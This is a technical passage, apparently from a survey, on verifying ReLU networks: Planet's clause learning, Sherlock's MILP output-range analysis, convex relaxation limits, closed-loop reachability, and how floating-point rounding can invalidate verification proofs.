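For the query y ≥ x1 + 1.6, the search goes as follows:

| Phases chosen | What the query requires | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| h1 active | x2 + h2 ≥ 1.6 | has a solution, e.g. x1 = x2 = h2 = 1 |
| h1 active, h2 active | x1 ≥ 1.6 | no solution |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | x2 ≥ 1.6 | no solution |
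| h1 inactive | h2 ≥ x1 + 1.6 | has a solution, e.g. x1 = x2 = −1, h2 = 1 |
| h1 inactive, h2 active | x2 ≤ −1.6 | no solution |
| h1 inactive, h2 inactive | x1 ≤ −1.6 | no solution |

The solutions in the first and fourth rows are not real violations. At the input (1, 1), b is 0 and h2 should be 0, but its triangle allows 1. Once the solver has chosen every phase, no triangles remain and the linear program describes the network exactly for that phase pattern, so any solution is a real counterexample. If every complete choice of phases is infeasible or is ruled out by an infeasible partial choice, the property holds. Planet is therefore sound and complete, apart from the numerical tolerance of its linear-programming solver.

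Learning from failed branches speeds up the search. In the example with y ≥ 2.5, if the solver starts before any tightening and sets h2 active and then h1 inactive, the linear program has no solution. This shows that these two phases can't occur together, but the solver can learn a stronger constraint. With h1 at 0, y equals h2, which is at most 2 in either phase. So h1 must be active, and adding this as a clause also lets the solver skip the branch where both are inactive.

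Ehlers finds such small infeasible subsets by elastic filtering. Each phase constraint can be violated, and a linear program minimises the total violation. In the example, h1 must exceed 0 by at least 0.5 for y to reach 2.5, while the constraint on h2 need not be violated. The method then enforces the violated constraint and solves again. The program now has no solution, so the enforced constraints, here just "h1 is inactive", form an infeasible subset. Its negation becomes the learned clause.

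Planet also infers new phases from those already chosen, just as a SAT solver makes the last literal in a clause true when all the others are false. If the search is for an input with y ≥ 1.5, setting h1 inactive leaves y = h2, so h2 must be active.

### The collision and digit experiments

Ehlers's first test network predicts from six numbers whether two vehicles will collide. It has a layer of 40 units, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 units and two outputs. The 500 queries came from binary searches for how far the input can move from a training example before the prediction changes, so some of them are only barely true or barely false.

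He compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi, running both solvers with and without his added linear constraints. Gurobi with the constraints was often faster than Planet, which is good evidence that the relaxation works well without Planet's own search. A later comparison suggests that the bounds are the reason. Bunel and colleagues encoded the aircraft networks as mixed-integer programs, and Gurobi was much slower with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from the triangles.

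The other network, a simplified design, recognises MNIST digits. Ehlers counts 1,341 nodes, although the layer sizes he lists add up to 1,357. The non-linear units include 48 max-pooling units with 16 inputs each and 18 ReLUs, which makes 16^48 · 2^18 = 2^210 conceivable patterns (Ehlers gives 2^162). One of his questions was whether noise could make the network read a given digit as another. Planet showed in 1 minute 46.8 seconds that noise of up to ±8% could not. For ±12%, it reached the four-hour time limit without settling the question.

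The steep jump from under two minutes to more than four hours is to be expected as the noise approaches the level at which the classification changes. Bunel and colleagues varied the margin by which a property is true or false in a set of small digit networks. Properties with a large margin were easy for all the verifiers they tried, and those with a small margin were much harder.

### Chosen safety cases instead of a full specification

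Ehlers regards a complete specification for such networks as unrealistic, so he proposes that engineers verify chosen safety cases instead. A safety case here is a set of inputs for which the right behaviour is clear, together with the output that the network must or must not give. Both of his experiments and the ten aircraft properties in the Reluplex paper have this form.

A list of safety cases, like a list of tests, can miss the image on which the network fails, but each case covers far more inputs than one test does. The proof for ±8% noise holds even if an adversary chooses the noise. Ehlers's proposal is modest, but it makes verification usable for perception networks, which will never have a full specification.

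How long a proof takes also affects the choice of safety cases. Engineers most want to know how the network behaves near its limits, where margins are small and proofs are slow. A list of safety cases that a verifier can finish may therefore over-represent the easy ones.

### What later verifiers kept

Bunel and colleagues showed that Planet and Reluplex are both special cases of branch and bound, a standard optimisation method. Branch and bound splits a problem into parts, computes a bound for each, and discards the parts whose bounds show that they can't contain a violation. They also proved that the mixed-integer encoding reduces to the triangle approximation when its 0/1 variables may take any value between 0 and 1.

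They then modified Planet to recompute all the bounds and rebuild the triangles after every split on a ReLU phase. The original builds its linear approximation once and keeps it during the search. On the query y ≥ x1 + 1.6, this change removes half the search. With h1 active, the triangle for h2 turns the requirement x2 + h2 ≥ 1.6 into x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. That confines b to [−0.8, 0.8], where the triangle for h2 is much thinner. The new triangle gives x2 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 0.8)/2 ≤ 1.4, which contradicts the requirement, so the solver never has to choose a phase for h2. The branch with h1 inactive closes in the same way.

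On a sample of the aircraft queries, the rebuilding variant took 1.69 seconds for each part of the search, about a thousand times as long as Planet's 1.5 milliseconds. It still did significantly better overall because it had to search far fewer parts. The best of the new methods, which splits the input region instead of the phases, solved 98.4% of 188 aircraft queries within an hour each. Reluplex, the best of the older tools, solved 79.3% in two hours. Planet did not solve any of the aircraft queries that have a counterexample. According to Bunel and colleagues, it returns a counterexample only after it has found a complete assignment of phases, and has no quick way to guess one earlier. But Planet was among the fastest on Ehlers's own collision queries.

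Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *PICID* that Ehlers's way of finding small conflicts for clause learning calls the linear-programming solver repeatedly. Their verifier, which combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver, instead uses the multipliers in Marabou's proof to pick out the bounds that take part in the contradiction. In the earlier example, the equation y − h1 − h2 = 0 contradicts y ≥ 2.5, h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2. Of these bounds, only h1 ≤ 0 came from a choice of phase, so the verifier can learn the clause "h1 is active" without solving further linear programs.

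On queries without a violation that both tools solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as a version of Marabou that produces proofs in the same format. But it was far from the fastest tool. With a limit of 90 minutes per query, PICID solved 137 of 180 aircraft queries on one core, while NeuralSAT, which also learns clauses but adds fast approximate methods, solved all 180. Learned clauses help, but fast bounding seems to matter more on these networks.

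Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry the clauses over from one query to the next. If two phases can't occur together in a violation anywhere in a region, they can't do so in a smaller region inside it either. A binary search for a robustness radius, like the searches behind Ehlers's 500 queries, can therefore reuse clauses learned at any larger radius. It can't reuse clauses learned at smaller radii, because the larger region may contain inputs that break them.

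They tried this in Marabou on 1,000 MNIST images. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of radii determined within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. Each search recorded about 107 conflicts, which led to only about 8 deductions. The method did better when the verifier repeatedly cut a difficult input region in half. In 491 queries of this kind about a spacecraft docking controller, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

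Some newer solvers also use Planet's basic design. The solver in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) keeps a convex relaxation for each undecided ReLU, switches to the exact formula once the phase is known, and stores learned clauses over the phases.

### Limits of treating each neuron separately

The triangle is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU when only a lower and an upper bound on its input are known. It does not capture how the values of two ReLUs depend on each other. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) accordingly describes Planet's constraints as the convex hull (the smallest convex set containing a given set) of each non-linearity "treated independently".

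How much this matters in practice was unclear until *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) put the earlier verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and computed the best result that any method in it could reach. In every case tested, even the optimal relaxation gave loose bounds on how often an attack could succeed. Better optimisation within the framework can't tighten these bounds further, so a more precise verifier needs either more splitting or constraints of a different kind.

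*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, using the bounds on each input to that sum. On the running network, this adds constraints such as h1 ≤ x2 + 1 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Summing these two gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without splitting or using the negated property.

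The gain depends on the question, though. For y − x1, whose true maximum is 1, the same constraints do no better than the triangles. At the input (0, 0), they allow both ReLUs to output 1, which makes y − x1 equal to 2. Only a constraint on the two ReLUs together, h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1, gives the right answer:

| Constraints used | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on y − x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | 5 |
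| Triangles | 3 | 2 |
| Each ReLU with its weighted sum | 2 | 2 |
| Both ReLUs together | 2 | 1 |
| True maximum | 2 | 1 |

Bunel and colleagues had already suggested constraining groups of ReLUs jointly. This is difficult because a network with 300 ReLUs has 44,850 pairs, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter for a given property.

Another option is to train networks that suit the relaxation. The 2019 barrier paper mentions that networks trained with interval bounds can have good certified accuracy even though interval bounds are usually loose. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) found in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that this approach also has a limit. For some functions of several inputs that are piecewise linear, convex and monotone, no ReLU network can be analysed exactly, even with the most precise single-neuron relaxations. For functions of a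 single input, more precise relaxations do enlarge the class of functions for which such a network exists.

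## Sherlock: computing the range of a network's outputs

Reluplex and Planet answer yes-or-no questions about a network. Sherlock solves the output-range problem, in which the computed interval may overshoot the true range by at most δ at either end. Dutta, Jha and colleagues introduced the method in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and tested it with δ = 0.001. In 2018 Dutta and colleagues published a revised version with mostly different experiments, which used δ = 0.05.

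The input region is a closed and bounded polyhedron P, so the output has a maximum on it. Sherlock computes the upper and lower ends of the output interval separately, using the same search with the direction reversed for the lower end.

### Local search and global queries

A single mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can maximise the output directly, but this can take very long. Climbing along the gradient is fast, but it may stop at an input that is only the best in its neighbourhood. Sherlock alternates between the two:

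1. Pick an input in P and run the network on it.
2. Search locally. As long as the activation pattern stays the same, the output is linear and the gradient gives its coefficients. A linear program therefore finds the best input in the current linear region in one step. Sherlock moves there, nudges the input slightly so that it can cross into a neighbouring region, and repeats this until the gains become too small. Call the output it reaches û.
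3. Query globally. Ask the MILP solver for any input in P whose output is at least û + δ.
4. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 from that input. If none exists, report u = û + δ as the upper end.

On the running network, suppose the search starts at (0.5, 0.2), where y = 1. Both ReLUs are active throughout the right triangle, so y = 2·x1 there and the gradient is (2, 0). The linear program maximises 2·x1 over the triangle and returns a point on the right edge, such as (1, 0), where y = 2. No neighbouring region has a higher value. With δ = 0.001, the global query finds no input with y ≥ 2.001, so Sherlock returns 2.001 as the upper bound. The search for the lower bound reaches (0, 0) and returns −0.001.

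The global query is necessary when the search starts at a point such as (−0.5, 0.1). Both ReLUs are inactive there, so the gradient is zero and local search has no direction to climb. The query for y ≥ 0.001 finds a better input, perhaps (0, 0.5), where y = 0.5. In that region y = x1 + x2, and the next linear program moves to the corner (1, 1), where y = 2. The query for y ≥ 2.001 then fails as before.

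The loop always ends, because each successful query raises the output by at least δ. If the search starts at the value u0 and the true maximum is u*, at most (u* − u0)/δ queries can succeed. When the loop ends, some input produces û, so û ≤ u*. The failed query shows that no input reaches û + δ, so u* is below u. Together these give the guarantee

u* ≤ u ≤ u* + δ.

The limit on the number of queries does not alone ensure that Sherlock makes few of them. Starting from y = 1 on the running network, the limit allows 1,000 successful queries. Local search keeps the actual number small. On the random networks in the 2017 version, Sherlock averaged between 2 and 5 iterations in most settings, although one network took 407.

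### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

To express a ReLU with linear constraints, the MILP needs a variable t that is either 0 or 1 and a large constant M. If the ReLU receives c and outputs d, the constraints are

d ≥ c, d ≤ c + M·t, d ≥ 0, d ≤ M·(1 − t).

With t = 0, the first two constraints force d = c, and since d can't be negative, the ReLU is active. With t = 1, the last two force d = 0, and the first then requires c ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. In each case M must be large enough that the other phase's upper bound doesn't exclude any valid value of d.

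If M is too small, the encoding excludes some of the network's actual behavior. With M = 0.5 on the running network, h1 and h2 could not exceed 0.5, and the solver would "prove" that y is at most 1.

If M is too large, the encoding is correct but slow to solve. A MILP solver begins by letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Adding the two upper bounds on d then eliminates t and leaves d ≤ (c + M)/2. On the running network this means

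y ≤ (a + M)/2 + (b + M)/2 = x1 + M.

With M = 2, the exact bound on a and b, the solver starts from an upper bound of 3, the same bound that Planet's triangles give. With M = 100, it starts from 101 and has to make up the difference by splitting cases. In the 2017 version, Dutta and colleagues use M to represent infinity, though they mention quick ways to estimate a smaller value. In the 2018 version, they compute M by interval analysis.

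Several groups developed MILP encodings at about the same time. Lomuscio and Maganti used one in 2017 to compute which outputs a ReLU network can reach, passing the problem directly to a standard solver. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess also used one in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, a year before Cheng and Nührenberg co-wrote the paper on activation-pattern monitors. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that these encodings and Sherlock's all bound a ReLU's input c by the same constant M in both directions. Their own encoding uses separate bounds, l ≤ c ≤ u. For a ReLU whose input lies between −0.5 and 2, the symmetric encoding needs M = 2, and its linear relaxation allows outputs up to 1 at c = 0. With separate bounds, the limit is 0.4. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always active or always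 inactive, it doesn't need a 0/1 variable.

Better bounds made verification much faster in one of their tests, on a digit classifier whose input pixels could each change by up to 0.1. When they computed the bounds for the small region around each image, each image took an average of 3.5 seconds, and the solver explored about 2 nodes of its search tree. When they computed the bounds once for all possible images, the averages were 58 seconds and 650 nodes, not counting an hour spent computing the shared bounds.

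### How local search helps the solver

A MILP solver works by branch and bound, splitting on variables t that have a fractional value in the relaxed problem. It can also add cuts, which are inequalities that exclude the fractional solution but no real one. For the query y ≥ 2.001 with M = 2, the tree looks like this:

| Phases fixed so far | Largest y in the relaxed problem |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
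| h1 inactive | 2 |
| h1 active | 3 |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 |

Every branch ends below 2.001, so five linear programs answer the query. The solver never needs to consider h2 when h1 is inactive, because the bound of 2 is already below 2.001. A solver that maximises y from scratch can't discard this branch until it finds an input where y = 2. Local search finds such an input at the start.

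This saves time on some networks but not others. In 2018, Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock on 16 networks with Gurobi solving the whole problem as a single MILP. On one core, Gurobi was usually faster on the smaller networks, where both took little time. Sherlock was faster on all six networks with more than 1,000 neurons. On one with 3,057 neurons, Sherlock took 1 hour 7 minutes and Gurobi took 15 hours.

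A network's size alone did not reliably predict how long Sherlock would take. Sherlock took almost six hours on a network with 3,822 neurons, but less than three and a half minutes on the largest network, which had 6,845 neurons in 127 layers. The largest network was fast because the first local search happened to reach the global maximum and the relaxed problem was tight enough to confirm it.

### Random networks, trained networks and Reluplex

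The 2017 version includes a more systematic test of where the method stops working. Dutta and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each of 14 settings, with every input between −1 and 1, and gave each tool 20 minutes per network. They varied the share of weights that were not zero. These are some of the results:

| Inputs | Hidden layers × ReLUs per layer | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
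|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Sherlock solved almost every network with 250 ReLUs when 5% of the weights were non-zero, but almost none when 20% were. Reluplex did worse overall, but eight of the twelve networks it solved in the second row were ones Sherlock had not solved.

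Trained networks with far more ReLUs were easier. Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to imitate known functions of two inputs:

| ReLUs | Sherlock | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 500 | 17.8 s | over 1 hour |
| 500 | 7.6 s | over 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | over 1 hour |
| 1,500 | 9 min 48 s | over 1 hour |

The small number of inputs probably explains much of this. The largest network would have about a million linear regions on its two-dimensional input space by Hanin and Rolnick's estimate (half the square of the number of ReLUs), far fewer than 2^1500.

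The comparison with Reluplex is not entirely even. Reluplex doesn't compute ranges, so Dutta and colleagues found them by bisection, which takes many queries, and stopped at a tolerance of 0.01 instead of 0.001. Many of its failures on the random networks were solver errors, not timeouts. In 2018 they gave Reluplex the easier task of checking the range Sherlock had found. It confirmed the range for 6 of the 16 networks and stopped with an internal error on the other 10. These results show that the Reluplex prototype was poorly suited to this task, but they are weaker evidence about the underlying algorithm.

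The 2017 version also applies Sherlock to a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 ReLUs. The network imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by optimising over a model of the system. For all states in the box [−0.5, 0.5]³, Sherlock computed a command range of [−2.68772, 3.00263].

Over the box, the controller's output therefore stays within an actuator limit of 3.1 but exceeds a limit of 3 for at least one state, since its true maximum is at least 3.00163.

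### Why separate output ranges can fail

For a classifier, Sherlock computes a range for each class's score. Dutta and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 350 hidden ReLUs, took an image of a 5, and allowed changes to a block of 5 × 10 pixels in the top left corner. The score for 5 stayed within [9.62, 13.4]. The highest any other score could reach was 5.71, for the digit 3. The score for 5 therefore always exceeds the others, which proves that no change to those pixels can alter the label. The proof covers changes to only 50 of the 784 pixels.

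The label may be safe even when the ranges overlap. For example, if we give the running network a second score equal to h1 + 0.3, then on the box with x1 in [0.6, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], the first score, y, lies in [1.2, 2] and the second in [0.7, 1.5]. These ranges alone would allow a second score of 1.5 and a first score of 1.2. But y − (h1 + 0.3) = h2 − 0.3, and h2 is at least 0.4 on this box, so the first score is always higher by at least 0.1.

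The 2017 version overlooks this when it states that a label is possible if and only if some combination of values from the separate ranges gives that label the highest score. The label is indeed impossible if no such combination exists, but it can also be impossible when one does, because there may be no input that produces that combination.

Computing the range of the difference between two scores, here [0.1, 0.9], solves this problem but takes one extra computation per rival class. Tjeng and colleagues instead put the scores into one MILP and search for an input at which a rival class scores higher than the correct one. They first use the separate ranges to drop any class that can never have the highest score.

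### Merging neurons into an interval network

Since computation time depends largely on the number of ReLUs, another approach is to compute the range on a smaller network. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2019) merges groups of neurons within a layer and replaces the weights with intervals. The result is an interval neural network, which has many possible outputs for each input. If these always include the original network's output, the range of the interval network contains the range of the original.

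In the running example, we can merge h1 and h2 into a single neuron H. Both have a weight of 1 on x1, so H has that weight too. Their weights on x2 are 1 and −1, so H gets the interval [−1, 1]. The weight from H to y has to be 2, because H replaces two neurons that each have an outgoing weight of 1. At the input (1, 0), for example, H is 1 and the original network outputs 2, but with an outgoing weight of 1 the merged network would output 1. In general, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal multiply the interval of outgoing weights by the number of merged neurons.

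To prove that this is sound, they set the merged neuron to the average of the values it replaces. At (0.5, 0.2), h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0.3, so the average is 0.5. H takes this value if its weight on x2 is 0, and doubling the value gives the correct output of 1.

They then compute the range of the merged network with a MILP. To avoid multiplying two unknowns, the encoding uses the smallest weight for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. This is valid only when the multiplied value is not negative, which is true of ReLU outputs but may not be true of inputs. For example, if x2 = −1 and its weight is in [−1, 1], the encoding gives a "lower" bound of 1 and an "upper" bound of −1. Negative inputs therefore have to be shifted before the encoding is sound.

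Merging makes the bounds less precise. For the running example, the merged network has the range [0, 4], no better than interval arithmetic. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Gurobi finished only with merging. As the number of remaining neurons grew from 2 to 32, the upper bound fell, but the solving time rose steeply. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal chose the groups at random, and with only two groups, the upper bound varied by a factor of two depending on the choice. They don't compare their bounds with those of interval arithmetic on the full network, so it is hard to tell how much solving the MILP improved the bounds.

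Later work addresses some of these limits. The original proof covers only ReLUs and intervals, but *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) extends the idea to other units and other ways of describing sets of weights. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons that have similar bounds on the given input region. In its example, three neurons with bounds [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] have outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so replacing them with that interval adds an uncertainty of only 0.1. The smaller network also yields a shorter proof.

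### Proving that a controlled system stays safe

In a control loop, the network reads the system's state and issues a command that changes it, then reads the new state. Limits on the command alone are not enough to show where the system will go. To prove the loop safe, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on, and checks that none of these sets contains an unsafe state.

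Computing the command's range first and then applying it to the state doesn't work well. Suppose the running network controls a system with the state (x1, x2). At each step x1 falls by a quarter of y and x2 halves. The initial states are again those with x1 in [0.6, 1] and x2 in [−0.2, 0.2], where y = 2·x1, so in reality x1 halves too. A calculation with separate ranges loses this connection:

| | x1 from separate ranges | True range of x1 |
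|---|---|---|
| Start | [0.6, 1] | [0.6, 1] |
| After 1 step | [0.1, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.5] |
| After 2 steps | [−0.25, 0.65] | [0.15, 0.25] |

The true set shrinks while the computed one grows, and after two steps the calculation can no longer prove that x1 stays positive. In *Sherlock*, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues avoid this loss within a step by making the new state the output and optimising over the network and the system together. They also bound chosen combinations of the state variables, such as x1 + x2. These bounds define a template polyhedron, which can describe a set of states more tightly than a box can.

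Sherlock can also combine several steps into one network, with a copy of the controller and system model for each step. This preserves the dependencies between steps, but the MILP grows with every copy. The 127-layer network mentioned above is a control loop unrolled in this way.

In their 2018 example, Dutta and colleagues proved that a controller brings a system with three state variables from a small starting box into a target box around the origin. To make the loop piecewise linear, they trained a second network, with 300 neurons, to imitate the system. The proof is therefore about the imitation, and it applies to the real system only if someone also bounds the difference between the two.

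More recent tools work with the differential equations directly. Four of them took part in a 2026 competition with 12 test problems, on which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report. Instead of solving MILPs, these tools push enclosing sets or linear bounds through the controller and the equations, and split the set of initial states when the result is too loose. Times for three of them on some of the problems were:

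| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steered vehicle reaches its goal | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22.5 s | 7.6 s |
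| Spacecraft docks within a speed limit | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two rows on the robot show that training can matter more than the choice of tool. The networks have the same architecture, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times as fast as the other.

One test addresses the question that Katz and colleagues left open about aircraft collision avoidance by including the aircraft's motion. It requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude over ten one-second steps. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools prove this for two of the four initial climb rates and find violations for the other two. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, only one of the four is safe. The violations show that a network's advice can be reasonable at each moment and still let the aircraft come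 too close.

No tool has solved the docking problem, although simulations of it look safe. CORA's reachable set grows without limit, as in the small example above, and JuliaReach's proof covers only half the range of initial speeds. On another problem, balancing a pole on a cart, CORA succeeded only with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its size in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of its volume. The controllers in the competition are also small, with at most a thousand neurons.

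A verdict can depend on how the loop is modelled. In a single-pendulum problem, the controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds and holds its command between readings. Three tools proved the system safe. The fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation. Both results are correct for the loop that was modelled in each case.

### The case for proof over monitoring

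Dutta and colleagues object that catching out-of-range commands with a monitor adds overhead and does not allow graceful recovery. They give no measurements for either objection, and each holds only for certain kinds of monitor and failure.

Checking at runtime that the controller's command stays within its two limits would add little overhead. The check takes two comparisons, whereas running the 500-neuron controller once takes about 61,000 multiplications.

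Recovery from an out-of-range command can also be simple. To keep y at or below 2.5, the software can send min(y, 2.5), which equals 2.5 − max(0, 2.5 − y) and takes only one more ReLU. The controller in the 2018 example similarly uses four extra layers to limit its output. With such a limiter, Sherlock isn't needed to prove that the command stays in range.

A limiter can't guarantee that the limited command is a good one, and the argument for proof is much stronger here. By the time a monitor detects that the car ahead is too close, it may be that no command can prevent a collision. The cruise-control proof in the 2026 competition rules this situation out in advance for every initial state in the set. I think the objection about recovery is right for failures that build up over several steps, but weak for a single number that exceeds a limit.

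The argument also assumes that a proof is available. When a controller has no proof, a monitor is the only safeguard left. Sherlock solved none of the random networks with 250 ReLUs and half their weights non-zero, and the docking problem is still open.

A proof depends on its assumptions. The range [−2.68772, 3.00263] holds only while each of the three state variables is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the cruise-control proof assumes that the car ahead brakes in one particular way. Checking these conditions during operation requires a runtime monitor. Six comparisons are enough for the three state variables, but it is much harder to decide what to compare for a camera image, so some later systems start the proof from a monitored layer inside the network instead.

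Sherlock's techniques can also be used while a system is running, as well as for proofs at design time. Dutta and colleagues describe an artificial pancreas in which a network predicts a patient's blood glucose an hour ahead. The controller uses these techniques to find insulin doses that keep the predicted glucose in the healthy range. Like a monitor, this computation has to run while the device is in use, so it must be fast enough to choose each dose in time.

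## Proofs and floating-point arithmetic

Proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but the running network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. Most verifiers round too. A network with a proof can therefore still misbehave because of rounding. It can also misbehave because the verifier has a bug, or because the property holds but doesn't describe the intended behavior.

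### The order of a sum

A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and −1000 from left to right gets 0, because the first sum, 1004, rounds to 1000. If it adds −1000 before the 4, it gets the correct total, 4. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives an example in double precision, which keeps about 16 digits: 2^53, 1 and −2^53 add up to 0 in that order, and to 1 if the two large numbers come first.

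A network's description doesn't specify the order in which the terms of each sum are added. A hidden unit may add hundreds of products, and a graphics processor splits such a sum among many threads. The order depends on the hardware, the software libraries and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), and on some systems it changes from run to run.

This matters when an output is close to a threshold. As a classifier, the running network answers "high" when y is larger than 1. In the right triangle y = 2·x1, so a verifier can prove that the answer is "high" wherever x1 is at least 0.504, because y is then at least 1.008. But at the input (0.504, 0.5), the three-digit computer gets

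- a = 0.504 + 0.5 = 1.004, rounded to 1.00
- b = 0.504 − 0.5 = 0.004
- y = 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, rounded to 1.00

and 1.00 is not larger than 1. If the same computer used the formula 2·x1, it would get 1.008, rounded to 1.01, and answer "high". Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that verifiers typically make this kind of substitution. To save time, they merge ReLUs that are always active into the next layer, which leads to different rounding errors from those of the deployed network.

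### Proofs that failed on real implementations

Jia and Rinard's main experiment used two small image classifiers trained to be robust, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They verified these with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer tool of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. For each network they took 32 darkened test images that the verifier found only just robust. They then searched each image's supposedly safe region for an image that the running network classified differently, and repeated the search for five ways of computing the convolutional layers. The table shows how many of the 32 robustness claims failed in each case.

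| How the layers were computed | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Of 320 claims, 82 failed, including 32 with the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors. These failures show that rounding can break a proof about a normally trained network when someone chooses the input. They don't indicate how often proofs fail on ordinary images, because the images tested had such small margins.

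Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that pushes linear bounds through the network. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were too loose to prove a claim with almost no margin, which happened to protect it from rounding errors. This protection fails if an attacker can also choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong on all five implementations.

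*No Soundness in the Real World* examines networks from untrusted sources more closely. It distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means correctly bounding the exact real-number output, from practical soundness, which means bounding every output the deployed network can produce. The experiments used MNIST classifiers with hidden behavior that depends on the machine's arithmetic instead of the image. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

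Eight verifiers, in ten configurations, checked four types of such networks on 100 images each. Since the hidden behavior could change nearly every answer, a practically sound verifier should have proved nothing. All ten configurations passed the easiest test, but four failed two of the other three tests, and six failed all three.

Every configuration failed two tests, but one of them is weaker evidence because its network behaved normally in all eight environments tried. That failure concerns an order of addition that could occur but did not in any of them. All these networks were designed to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The results matter most to someone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it.

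### Remedies for rounding and their costs

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, for example proving y ≤ 2.49 to claim y ≤ 2.5. Planet uses a fixed margin of 0.0001 when it compares values. The right margin depends on the arithmetic and on the size of the numbers. On the three-digit computer, a single rounding near 1 can change a value by 0.005, fifty times Planet's margin. Jia and Rinard warn that margins give no guarantee, partly because an attacker who controls the weights can scale the scores.

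Outward rounding is interval arithmetic that always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For the input (0.504, 0.5), this puts a in [1.00, 1.01] and y in [1.00, 1.02], so the verifier no longer reports that the answer is "high". However, the verifier also fails to prove some properties that the deployed network satisfies.

Outward rounding also has to follow the deployed network's order of operations. In the sum of 1000, 4 and −1000, a verifier that adds −1000 before 4 makes no rounding error and returns [4, 4], which does not contain the 0 that the network produces if it adds 4 before −1000. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, interval arithmetic is practically sound if the deployed order is fixed and the verifier follows it, but this is not guaranteed if the order is unknown or varies. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find the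 lowest possible result, and the paper conjectures that finding the lowest and highest results is NP-hard.

Claims of floating-point soundness therefore need to specify the deployed system. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, they limit this claim to runs on a CPU, although PyRAT can also use a GPU.

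Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove rounding from the verifier, but it is likely to be slow, and every bound computed beforehand would also have to be exact. The result would apply only to a deployed network that computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that did so. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead applies general software verifiers to the network's code, including its floating-point operations. These verifiers model the deployed network more faithfully, but they don't scale well to large networks.

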